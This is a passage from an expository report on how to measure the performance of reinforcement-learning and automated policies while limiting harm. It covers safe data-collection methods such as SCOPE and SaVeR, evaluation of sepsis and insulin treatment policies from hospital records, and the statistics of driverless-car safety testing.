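Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate is unbiased, that its variance is no higher than when the target policy runs, and that the behavior policy meets the limit on J^c. The variance is no higher because the target policy always satisfies the limit, so the search can choose it if no other policy is better.

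SCOPE requires a policy to meet the limit in every state, which is stricter than meeting it over the whole episode. A policy can't take more risk in one state and make up for it by taking less in another, so SCOPE may miss a policy with even lower variance that meets the original limit.

**The proofs assume that the expected rewards and harms are known exactly, but in practice SCOPE estimates them from old records.** Chen and colleagues found a formula for r̃ that can use records of individual steps, even if nobody knows which policy produced them. Errors in these estimates don't usually bias the result, because the importance weights depend only on the two policies' probabilities, which the engineers know. But if the records understate the harm of an action, the behavior policy can exceed the limit without warning. When records are very scarce, Chen and colleagues recommend running the target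 policy instead.

### How much harm SCOPE saved in simulation

Chen and colleagues first tested SCOPE in Gridworld, a set of simulated grids in which a program moves up, down, left or right. The larger grid had 27,000 states, counting each position at each time step separately. They generated rewards and costs at random, set ε to 0 and averaged the results over 30 target policies with 30 runs each.

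Relative to a safety cost of 1 per episode for the target policy, SCOPE's cost on the smaller grid was about 0.86, ROS's was 1.08 and ODI's was about 1.60. The main text reports that matching the accuracy the target policy reaches at a total cost of 1,000 took a total cost of 880 with ODI and 425 with SCOPE.

These totals don't fit the rest of the paper. Dividing each total by the cost per episode gives about 494 episodes for SCOPE and 550 for ODI. SCOPE would then have needed fewer episodes, but Chen and colleagues report that ODI reduced the variance slightly more.

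The appendix gives different totals for the same grid, 472 for SCOPE and 738 for ODI. These totals imply about 548 episodes for SCOPE and 461 for ODI, which agrees with the appendix's variance for ODI. The figure of 425 also appears as the paper's result for a simulated pendulum, so it may be a copying error. By the appendix's figures, SCOPE did about 53 percent less harm than running the target policy and 36 percent less than ODI. The main text gives these reductions as 57.5 percent and 50 percent.

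The second set of tests used five simulated robots. In the table, running the target policy would score 1 for variance, 1 for cost per episode and 1,000 for total cost.

| Robot | SCOPE: variance | SCOPE: cost per episode | SCOPE: total cost | ODI: variance | ODI: cost per episode | ODI: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.835 | 0.897 | 746 | 0.811 | 1.397 | 1,136 |
| Hopper | 0.596 | 0.930 | 552 | 0.542 | 1.523 | 824 |
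| Inverted double pendulum | 0.778 | 0.876 | 681 | 0.724 | 1.399 | 1,014 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.439 | 0.961 | 425 | 0.351 | 1.743 | 615 |
| Walker | 0.728 | 0.953 | 694 | 0.696 | 1.485 | 1,031 |

SCOPE reduced the total cost by between 25.4 percent on Ant and 57.5 percent on the inverted pendulum. ODI had the lowest variance on all five robots, but on three of them its total cost was higher than running the target policy, because the extra harm in each episode outweighed the savings from running fewer episodes.

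In every row, multiplying variance by cost per episode gives almost exactly the reported total, as the formula for total expected harm predicts.

In these tests, the Gridworld costs were random numbers. For the robots, Chen and colleagues used the size of each movement command, because large commands cause sudden changes that may be unsafe. Neither cost represented actual damage, so the results show that SCOPE can reduce a cost that someone has already defined and recorded, but not how often low-variance policies are dangerous in practice.

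### Limits tied to a trusted policy

SCOPE compares the behavior policy with the target policy, so its limit makes sense only if running the target policy would be acceptable. Wan and colleagues point out that safety concerns typically prevent running the target policy. Their framework, Safe Exploration for Policy Evaluation and Comparison (SEPEC), instead compares the behavior policy with a baseline policy already in use, and requires it to earn at least a fraction 1 − ε of the baseline's expected reward. SEPEC therefore measures harm as lost reward and has no separate safety cost.

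SEPEC covers problems with one decision per episode, and Wan and colleagues mainly use it to estimate how much better or worse the target policy is than the baseline policy. If all that is known about the rewards is that they lie between 0 and 1, the limit requires the behavior policy to give every action at least 1 − ε times its probability under the baseline policy. If it gave any action less, it would break the limit when only that action had a nonzero reward.

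In one example, the baseline policy picks three actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and the target policy picks them with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Both policies pick the third action equally often, so it can't affect the difference between them. Without a safety limit, the best behavior policy would split its runs evenly between the first two actions.

With a tolerance of 10 percent, SEPEC assigns the three actions probabilities of 0.36, 0.19 and 0.45. It moves all the probability it can to the second action, which the baseline policy rarely tries. Its worst-case bound on the variance is about 23 percent lower than that of a simpler design engineers often choose, which runs the baseline policy 90 percent of the time and the target policy 10 percent. Past records can loosen the limit further by ruling out some of the possible rewards. For instance, if they show that the third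 action yields almost no reward, the behavior policy can pick it less often.

Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024), in *SaVeR*, extend the use of a baseline policy to sequences of decisions and measure safety separately from reward. Each action has a constraint value, where a higher number means a safer action. After any number of episodes k, the behavior policies must satisfy

total expected constraint value so far ≥ (1 − α) × k × baseline policy's value per episode,

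where α is the tolerated shortfall. Before each episode, SaVeR calculates a safety budget, which is a cautious estimate of the left side minus the right side. If K is the total number of episodes, the switching rule is:

- If the budget is negative, run the baseline policy.
- If the budget is zero or more and this is one of the first √K episodes, run an exploration policy to learn how safe each action is.
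- If the budget is zero or more after that, run the policy currently estimated to give the lowest error.

Suppose the baseline policy scores 10 per episode and α is 0.1, so the average has to stay at 9 or above. If SaVeR could measure safety exactly, ten baseline episodes would add 10 to the budget, enough to offset two episodes that score only 4. SaVeR checks the budget only before each episode, so a bad episode can push it below zero. The baseline policy then runs until the budget recovers.

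Mukherjee and colleagues compare SaVeR with an ideal method that follows the same safety rule but already knows how noisy each reward is. With n decisions in total, the gap between the two methods' mean squared errors shrinks at a rate of about n^(−3/2), and no method can make it shrink faster. Running the target policy itself gives an error that shrinks at a rate of 1/n. Four times as much data therefore divides SaVeR's gap by about 8 and the target policy's error by 4. SaVeR's total error also shrinks at a rate of 1/n, because the ideal method's error does.

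The proof covers environments shaped like a tree, where only one path leads to each state. It also assumes that SaVeR is given the probability that each action leads to each state and the safety level of the baseline policy. In simulations, SaVeR had a lower error than a method that switches between the target and baseline policies, including on a small grid that is not a tree. SaVeR also had a lower error than SEPEC in the tests with one decision per episode.

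**Some problems have no good solution under a safety limit.** Mukherjee and colleagues describe a problem with three actions. The baseline action has a constraint value of 0.5, the second 0.5 + α, and the third 0. The third action also has the noisiest reward, with a variance of 0.25 compared with 0.001 for the other two.

If the target policy picks all three actions equally often, an unrestricted method would use the third action in about 89 percent of its runs. With α at 0.1, the safety rule allows at most 25 percent, even if all the other runs use the safest action. The error is then more than three times as large as without the rule, however many runs the engineers make. The difference between the two errors shrinks only at a rate of 1/n, so even a method that knew all the noise levels could not reach the faster rate. Mukherjee and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption.

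### Later work mostly leaves the limit out

Three later papers on data collection minimize error without setting a limit on harm. Goodall and colleagues adapt ODI to training by having a separate behavior policy collect the data the target policy learns from. On the simulated Ant robot, this increased the average return after training from 1,106 to as much as 1,690. They don't measure whether the behavior policy did more harm. Douglas and colleagues say that companies want users to have a good experience during data collection, but the paper's method doesn't require this, and the higher reward is a side effect of minimizing the error.

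The third paper, *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), is by a group that includes all three of SCOPE's authors and deals with simulators that don't quite match the real world. Its method searches for the plausible change in the environment that would increase the variance most, then adjusts the behavior policy to reduce the variance under that change. Under each method's own worst case, variance increased more for two earlier methods, including ROS, than for running the target policy.

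SCOPE's harm limit could have a similar weakness, since it relies on past records. If a pump has worn out since then, a setting that was harmless in the records may now overheat the hall. The 2026 paper tests only how changes in the environment affect the variance.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) warns that unconstrained exploration can lead a learner into risky areas, and presents a method that limits the cost of exploring. Like the method in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, this one collects data to find a better policy, so it doesn't choose the runs that would best measure a fixed policy.

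An evaluation could switch to a cautious policy in the middle of an episode if the expected cost gets too high, as Wendl and colleagues' learner does. SaVeR switches only between episodes, so it can't stop one that is going badly. But if the cautious policy never takes some of the actions that the target policy would take after the switch, the data contain no examples of them to weight up, and the importance-weighted estimate may be biased.

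### Damage that lasts beyond the episode

Chen and colleagues justify their limit partly by the risk of irreversible damage, but their model can't represent damage that outlasts an episode. The first state of every episode is drawn from the same distribution regardless of what happened before, so if a controller wrecks a compressor in one episode, the next still begins with a working one.

In a real plant, a compressor that broke in one episode would still be broken in the next. Later episodes would measure how the controller performs on damaged equipment, which isn't what the engineers wanted to know. The damage would also continue to cause harm in episodes where the controller did nothing wrong. SCOPE's proofs don't cover either effect, because they assume the episodes are independent repetitions of the same test.

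A designer could assign the whole future loss to the action that broke the compressor. This would make the action look as harmful as it is, but the model would still start the next morning with a new compressor. The designer could instead treat the entire test as one long episode, so that the damage stays in the state. But that would leave only one episode to average, and the importance weights would multiply over months of decisions.

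Permanent damage also makes it more important to limit harm over the whole test. In the two-action example, suppose that B has a 2 percent chance of destroying the equipment each time. The target policy then carries a 1 percent risk per run, or 98 percent over the planned 400 runs. A behavior policy that picks B with probability 0.6 raises the risk per run to 1.2 percent but needs only 150 runs, so the total risk falls to 84 percent. At a probability of 0.75, only one run is needed, so the total risk is 1.5 percent. A rule against any extra risk per run would exclude both of these policies and leave the engineers with the target policy and its 98 percent total risk.

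SCOPE reduces total risk when it saves enough runs, but it doesn't limit that risk. Engineers who cared mainly about total harm could minimize the variance multiplied by the harm per run. For permanent damage, they would also need to limit the chance of it happening even once during the whole test. A limit on average harm per run doesn't do this, and it doesn't distinguish rare disasters from frequent small losses.

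SCOPE sets its safety limit relative to the target policy. If an untested controller would overheat the hall every second day, SCOPE with ε at 0 allows a behavior policy that does the same. Chen and colleagues chose a relative limit because they wanted to improve on running the target policy, and because there might be no policy that satisfies a fixed limit. They note that engineers can use a fixed limit instead. But the target policy might then exceed it, and the proof that SCOPE never increases the variance would no longer apply.

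A baseline policy with an accepted level of harm avoids this problem, but SaVeR's budget creates another by letting a series of safe episodes offset a dangerous one. That may be reasonable for slightly warm days in a server hall, where the monthly average is what matters. But if the dangerous episode destroys the compressor, neither the earlier safe days nor running the baseline policy afterward can undo the damage. SEPEC has no such budget, but it measures only lost reward, so it would miss any damage that the reward leaves out.

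Moldovan and Abbeel's rover could move only if it would probably be able to get home afterward. None of these evaluation methods includes a similar check. An engineer could add one by excluding any action that might do permanent damage, if someone knows which actions those are. But if the target policy relies on an excluded action, the test can no longer measure what that action contributes to the policy's value. The engineer then has to accept some risk, accept a gap in the estimate, or look for the missing information in records of earlier runs.

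## Sepsis and diabetes: judging treatment policies from past records

Hospitals keep detailed records of how doctors treated patients and which patients survived. Researchers can use these records to estimate how well a new treatment policy would work before trying it on patients. The doctors' past decisions serve as the behavior policy, so the evaluation itself does no new harm. But without experiments, researchers can't collect more informative data, and their estimates can be very inaccurate.

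Much of this research deals with sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors in intensive care treat it with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too much fluid can harm the organs, and vasopressors can deprive tissue of blood. Doctors vary widely in how much of each they give.

### The AI Clinician

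In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues describe a system that learned from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps. Each step had 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, and an algorithm grouped similar steps into 750 states. The actions were the 25 combinations of five dose levels of fluid and five of vasopressor. The only reward came at the end, 100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.

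The researchers counted how often each action led from one state to another, then calculated the policy with the highest expected return. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the system wouldn't recommend treatments doctors had rarely tried.

They then used importance weights to estimate the policy's value from records it had not learned from, including 79,073 admissions at other US hospitals. On a scale from −100 to 100, the doctors' policy scored 56.9 on those admissions and the AI Clinician's scored 84.5. The AI Clinician generally recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it would have given vasopressors 30 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for the doctors.

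### How 20,000 records become 20

Suppose doctors choose evenly between two options at each of ten decisions, and the target policy always picks one particular option. The chance that a patient's record matches the policy all the way through is

(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024.

Out of 20,000 records, about 20 match. Each of those gets a weight of 1,024, and the rest get a weight of zero. The *effective sample size* measures how many equally weighted records would be about as informative as the weighted ones. For weights w, a standard formula is

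effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw².

Here it equals the number of matching records, about 20.

Komorowski and colleagues evaluated a version of the policy that follows the recommendation 99 percent of the time and does something else 1 percent of the time. Records that don't match the recommendation then get a very small weight instead of none. In the two-option example, this raises the effective sample size only from about 20 to about 24.

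Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured the problem on sepsis records from the same Boston database. Three of the co-authors had helped develop the AI Clinician. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had a nonzero weight under a learned policy. If about 20 percent of patients die, a sample of 25 gives the death rate to within 16 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for a sample of 3,855.

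The 25 patients also had unusually short records, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients, because a short record has fewer chances to differ from the policy. Even a policy of always making the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

The standard unweighted versions of importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. Weighted versions, which divide by the total of the weights, gave more plausible values but introduced bias. One of them gave its highest value to the policy of never giving either drug. The only records that match this policy come from patients who received neither drug, and those patients were less sick to begin with.

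Jeter and colleagues (2019) raised a similar objection to the AI Clinician. In their reanalysis, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' policy. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and a small part of the data. They agreed that the no-drug estimate reflects only the healthiest patients, but argued that the AI Clinician couldn't have benefited from the same bias, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give.

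The system clearly had not just learned to withhold treatment. But patients whose treatment matches a policy can be unusual in other ways, as the short records in Gottesman and colleagues' data show. Komorowski and colleagues also pointed out that in more than two-thirds of the 750 states, over 5 percent of clinicians had chosen the recommended action. This makes single recommendations look reasonable, but it is weak evidence about a whole course of treatment. If doctors choose the recommended action 5 percent of the time, only one record in 8,000 matches for three decisions in a row.

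As further evidence, the 2018 paper reported that patients whose doses came closest to the AI Clinician's advice had the lowest death rate. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their own learned policy, but also for a random policy and for one that never treats anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so a policy can look good on this test just because it usually recommends small doses.

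### What the records leave out

A larger database can make up for a small effective sample size, but it can't correct for *hidden confounding*, in which something missing from the records affects both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death from 50 to 40 percent in severe cases and from 10 to 5 percent in mild ones. Doctors can see at the bedside which cases are severe, and they give the drug to 80 percent of severe cases and 20 percent of mild ones.

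| | Given the drug | Not given the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 320 of 800 die | 100 of 200 die |
| Mild cases | 10 of 200 die | 80 of 800 die |
| All cases | 33% die | 18% die |

If the records don't show severity, researchers see only the last row, where a drug that saves lives in both groups appears to nearly double the death rate. With a million records, the death rates would still be 33 and 18 percent, and the researchers would be more confident in the wrong conclusion.

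Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can establish that the records include every confounder. Someone who knows the disease has to judge whether anything important is missing. Researchers can also calculate how bad the result might be if something is missing. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports that, in a sepsis simulator, one worst-case estimate of a policy's value fell from 0.53 to 0.34 as the method allowed for larger hidden errors. The calculation still depends on someone's guess about how large those errors could be.

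Importance weights are also harder to calculate accurately in hospitals than for a behavior policy that engineers designed, because nobody knows the exact probability that a doctor would choose a given dose. Partly for this reason, *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), which presents a later system for sepsis, leaves out off-policy evaluation.

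### A rule for starting vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to a narrower question. Patients in septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors then decide whether and when to add a second drug, vasopressin. The study used records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals to learn and test a rule that makes this decision every hour, but it did not use the rule to treat anyone.

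In the three outside databases, doctors started vasopressin in 31 percent of patients, and the rule would have started it in 87 percent. When doctors' decisions agreed with the rule, the odds of death were 19 percent lower, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients. The researchers also looked for effects that shouldn't exist, such as a link between following the rule and dying in an odd-numbered hour, and found none.

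However, the result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward equal weight. They also calculated an "E-value" of 1.46, which means that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it were associated with both following the rule and surviving by a ratio of about 1.46. For example, a hospital team that gives antibiotics quickly might also start vasopressin quickly.

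Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, point out that the data did not record antibiotics or whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. They also criticize the reward, which subtracted 20 for a death but added 1 for a decrease in the norepinephrine dose. Over several days, many small decreases could outweigh the penalty for a death. Randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs have found at most a small effect on mortality, with a relative risk of 0.95 and a margin of error that includes no effect. Murray and colleagues therefore urge caution, although they think better timing might still save lives.

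### Harm that comes later

If an estimate from records is wrong, the harm avoided during the evaluation may occur when hospitals adopt the policy. Suppose a policy looks better than current practice in the records but raises the death rate by 2 percentage points. A trial that gives it to 1,000 patients would cause about 20 extra deaths. Using it on 100,000 patients without a trial would cause about 2,000, and hospitals might not notice because they would have no comparable patients still treated under current practice.

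Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating policies that stay close to what doctors already do. This makes more of the records usable and limits the damage if the evaluation is wrong, but it limits how much the policy can improve on current care.

After the AI Clinician paper appeared, Imperial BRC (2018), a research center that supported the work, announced that the next step was a trial in UK hospitals. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues stressed that the system was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients as a medical device.

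### Insulin doses for 16 patients

A learned policy for insulin did reach patients. Too little insulin leaves a diabetic patient's blood sugar high, while too much can lower it enough to cause unconsciousness or death. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a system on the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai. The training simulated patients' responses to insulin with a learned model and penalized doses that differed from the doctors'.

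The researchers first compared the system's recommendations for 40 past patients with those of 15 doctors, judging both against a panel of specialists. The system's average error was 1.18 units of insulin, lower than the junior doctors' 1.46 but higher than the senior doctors' 0.95. The researchers then ran a blind comparison on records from another hospital. Finally, specialists reviewed the system's plans at the bedside for 20 current patients and decided whether to use them.

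The researchers waited until then to run a feasibility trial, with 16 patients for up to five days each. They excluded anyone who was pregnant, awaiting surgery or suffering from certain acute complications of diabetes. The hospital provided standard meals and measured blood sugar seven times a day. A doctor confirmed the doses twice a day and could reject any recommendation, but accepted 90.2 percent of them.

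Average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and no patient had severe low blood sugar. Patients spent 1.2 percent of the time below the target range on the first day and 1.3 percent on the last.

**The trial had no comparison group.** When planning it, Wang and colleagues assumed that doctors adjusting insulin without the system would lower blood sugar by 2.5 mmol/L. They observed the same fall with the system, so the result is no evidence that it did better than doctors would have. With 16 patients, the trial was also too small to rule out serious harm. If the true risk of severe low blood sugar were 17 percent per patient, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing no cases.

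The doctors could reject doses, which protected the patients but makes the system's safety harder to judge, since the rejected doses may have been the most dangerous. This safeguard is weaker in sepsis. A doctor can spot an absurd dose, but *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to AI advice on sepsis, describes the effect of treatment on any one patient as largely unknowable. A doctor may therefore be unable to recognize a plausible recommendation that is slightly harmful.

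Researchers can let a system learn from patients directly when its actions are less dangerous. In the REINFORCE trial, described in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, the system chose text messages to encourage people to take their diabetes medication. A poorly chosen message might not help, but it is far less dangerous than a wrong insulin dose.

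### How clinical trials limit harm

A randomized trial runs an unproven policy on people because past records can't show whether it works. Random assignment doesn't depend on how sick a patient looks, so it removes the hidden confounding. In the drug example above, giving the drug to a random half of the patients would reveal the true death rates of about 22.5 percent with it and 30 percent without it.

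Doctors generally consider such a trial ethical only if experts are unsure which treatment is better (equipoise). St Emlyn's' *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial* describes this uncertainty about how to balance fluids and vasopressors in early septic shock. The ARISE FLUIDS trial randomly assigned 1,000 patients to either less fluid with early vasopressors or more fluid with later vasopressors. According to MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian study finds no survival benefit from earlier vasopressors*, the trial took place in 51 hospitals and found no difference in its main outcome, which was based on time spent in the hospital over three months.

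An earlier trial that restricted fluids in intensive care also found no significant difference in deaths after 90 days. Medical Xpress' *No fewer deaths seen with restricted IV fluid for septic shock* (2022) reports serious adverse events in 29.4 percent of patients on restricted fluids and 30.8 percent on standard care.

The AI Clinician also tended to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor, so these results weaken the case for its general approach. They don't refute its individual recommendations, because both trials assigned a broad strategy to a whole group, while the AI Clinician adjusts its doses to each patient.

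Another trial, VASSPR, studies when to add vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes how 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho switch between adding it when the dose of other vasopressors is low and waiting until that dose is high. Doctors can depart from the assigned strategy for any patient. The main outcome is death within 28 days. The trial has 2,050 participants, and BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists July 2026 as the completion date for the main outcome.

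VASSPR compares two simple thresholds, so it can't test the hourly rule that Kalimouttou and colleagues learned. Small effects are also hard to detect. If about 40 percent of patients died, a simple trial with 2,050 patients would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in mortality of about 6 percentage points, but it would need nearly 19,000 patients to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 2 points.

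Drug trials usually begin with a small number of closely watched patients and expand only if the results are acceptable. Each stage can rule out rarer harms than the one before. For example, if none of the 300 patients in a trial suffers a particular harm, the risk of that harm is probably below 1 percent.

In large trials, an independent monitoring board typically reviews the results at planned intervals and can recommend stopping early. The board needs a strict rule for stopping, because each extra check is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. If it checked five times and stopped whenever chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5 percent of the time, it would wrongly find a difference in about 14 percent of trials of equally good treatments. One common rule is to stop early only if chance alone would produce a difference that large in fewer than 1 in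 1,000 trials.

This strictness can lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose 40 percent of patients die on one treatment and 30 percent on the other. With 200 patients in each group, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time if the treatments were equally good, so the trial continues. With 500 in each group, the same difference meets the stricter rule. By then, another 300 patients have received the worse treatment, and if the difference is real, about 30 of them die who would have survived on the other. For this reason, boards often require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

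### The cost of withholding a better treatment

Patients also die when a better treatment arrives late. Komorowski and colleagues estimate that reducing sepsis mortality by even a small percentage would save tens of thousands of lives a year worldwide. Gottesman and colleagues criticize the methods but still consider it unethical to ignore records that could improve care.

Whether to wait for a trial depends on how much confidence the records justify. Suppose a policy for 100,000 patients a year has a 60 percent chance of lowering the death rate by 2 percentage points and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. If hospitals adopt it immediately and never discover a mistake, they save 4,000 lives over ten years on average. If they first run a two-year trial that correctly determines whether the policy works, and adopt it only if it does, they save 9,600. But if the policy had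 a 95 percent chance of lowering the death rate, immediate adoption would save 18,000 lives and waiting for the trial would save 15,200.

Estimates based on 25 usable patients, or on records that leave out antibiotics, rarely justify that much confidence. Refusing both the policy and the trial would leave the question open, and if the policy was better, patients would go on dying without it. VASSPR avoids part of this dilemma by comparing two versions of a treatment doctors already use, so its patients don't have to go without vasopressin while researchers find out when to start it.

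## Driverless cars: measuring risk by exposing the public to it

Hospitals can learn something about a new treatment policy from past patients. The developer of a driverless car has less evidence, because records of human driving show the mistakes that people make rather than those that software makes. The software has to drive on public roads before anyone can know how often it hurts passengers, pedestrians or other drivers.

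Driving software detects objects, predicts where they will go, and plans the car's path, often by imitating human drivers. Reinforcement learning is only one of the methods engineers use to build it. The finished software is a policy whatever the method, and measuring how dangerous it is requires running it.

### Three deaths in 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organization RAND, calculated how far a driverless car would have to travel to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If a car has a death rate of F per mile, the chance that it covers n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n. To show with 95 percent confidence that the car's rate is no higher than F, it has to drive without a death until that chance falls to 5 percent:

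n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

Those miles are the statistical cost of the test. The safety cost is the number of deaths along the way. For a car exactly as safe as human drivers, that is

275 million × 1.09 / 100 million ≈ 3 deaths.

Such a car would therefore kill three people on average over the distance needed to show that it is no worse than human drivers. It would also fail the test 95 percent of the time, because one death is enough to fail. A car ten times as safe would kill 0.3 people on average and would pass about 74 percent of the time.

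Less severe harms take fewer miles to measure because they happen more often. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the same test for injuries takes 3.9 million miles. The expected number of events is still three, but they are injuries instead of deaths.

Showing that a car is slightly safer than human drivers is much harder. The first row of the table is for a car exactly as safe as human drivers. The other rows are for safer cars and a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The expected deaths are the miles multiplied by the car's own death rate, as in the formula for total harm.

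| What the test has to show about the death rate | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No higher than for human drivers | 275 million, with no deaths | 12.5 years | 3 |
| Lower, when the car is 20% safer | 11 billion | 518 years | 99 |
| Lower, when the car is 5% safer | 215 billion | nearly 10,000 years | about 2,230 |

Not all of these deaths are additional. If the cars carry passengers who would otherwise have driven themselves, human drivers would have killed a similar number of people over the same distance. Deaths during trips made only to collect data are additional.

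### Why injuries give an earlier answer

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. That project became Waymo, which now runs a robotaxi service. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance in the first row of the table.

Waymo compares its crash record with an estimate for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Human drivers would have had about 1,023 crashes that injured someone, and Waymo's cars had about 182, or 82 percent fewer. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, and Waymo's cars had about 3.

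Chance could easily have moved the count of 182 up or down by about 25, but that is small next to a difference of 841. Deaths are too rare for this kind of comparison. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the distance Waymo drove. Even if Waymo's cars had caused only one, average drivers would cause one or none over that distance about 20 percent of the time. Waymo says it has too few miles to test deaths separately, so it counts them together with serious injuries.

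A large improvement is easier to prove than a small one. If a fleet's death rate were 82 percent below the human rate, a test of about 435 million miles that allowed at most one death would have a 79 percent chance of showing that the fleet was safer. The expected number of deaths during the test would be 0.85, compared with 99 in the test of the car that is 20 percent safer. But nobody knows whether deaths fall by the same percentage as injuries.

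The comparison also has to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles. A robotaxi that travels 100 miles and then hits a human driver has had one crash in 100 miles, although it is no more likely to crash than they are. Waymo therefore counts every crashed vehicle in the human data. The national death rate doesn't include this adjustment, so a small fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would probably be involved in more than three deaths over 275 million miles.

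Waymo has an interest in the result, but it uses crash reports that companies must file with federal regulators, and it publishes the data for others to check. It also adjusts the injury crash rate for human drivers upward, because people don't report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police, but they had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

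Both analyses combine different versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, said that constant changes to the cars and software make firm conclusions difficult (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). In policy evaluation terms, the data come from a series of older policies, while passengers ride with the newest one. At 4 million miles a week, a fleet would need more than a year to drive 275 million miles with a single version, but less than a week to drive the 3.9 million miles for the injury test. Waymo tests each new version before release, but the combined crash record can't show whether the latest update made the cars more dangerous.

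### Construction zones on the freeway

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because its cars have driven relatively few miles on freeways. The company began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. It suspended freeway trips after incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area the following April and May, and recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. It gradually resumed them starting in late July.

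On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department blamed "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures.

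Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets but kept operating on city streets. It says the incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Sataua reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

The DMV acted before there were enough crashes to compare Waymo with human drivers on freeways. A clinical trial's monitoring board usually looks for a difference in patient outcomes, but a regulator can also act on near misses. These happen more often than injuries, so they can reveal a problem sooner and with less harm to people. However, nobody knows how many construction-zone incursions it takes to cause a death. The ban therefore doesn't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways, nor does the record on city streets show that they are safer there.

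### A person ready to take over

Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Safety drivers like these stand by to prevent a crash while the developer collects data on real roads. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), companies with testing permits covered more than 9 million miles on the state's roads in the year to November 2025. They had to report when a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern.

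A takeover may prevent a crash, but it also prevents anyone from observing what the software would have done. The insulin trial had the same problem with the doses that doctors rejected. Kalra and Paddock note that developers can analyze a takeover afterward to judge whether the car would have crashed on its own. That judgment depends on a model of how the car and everyone around it would have behaved.

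Safety drivers also get bored. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, never correctly predicted her path, and wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

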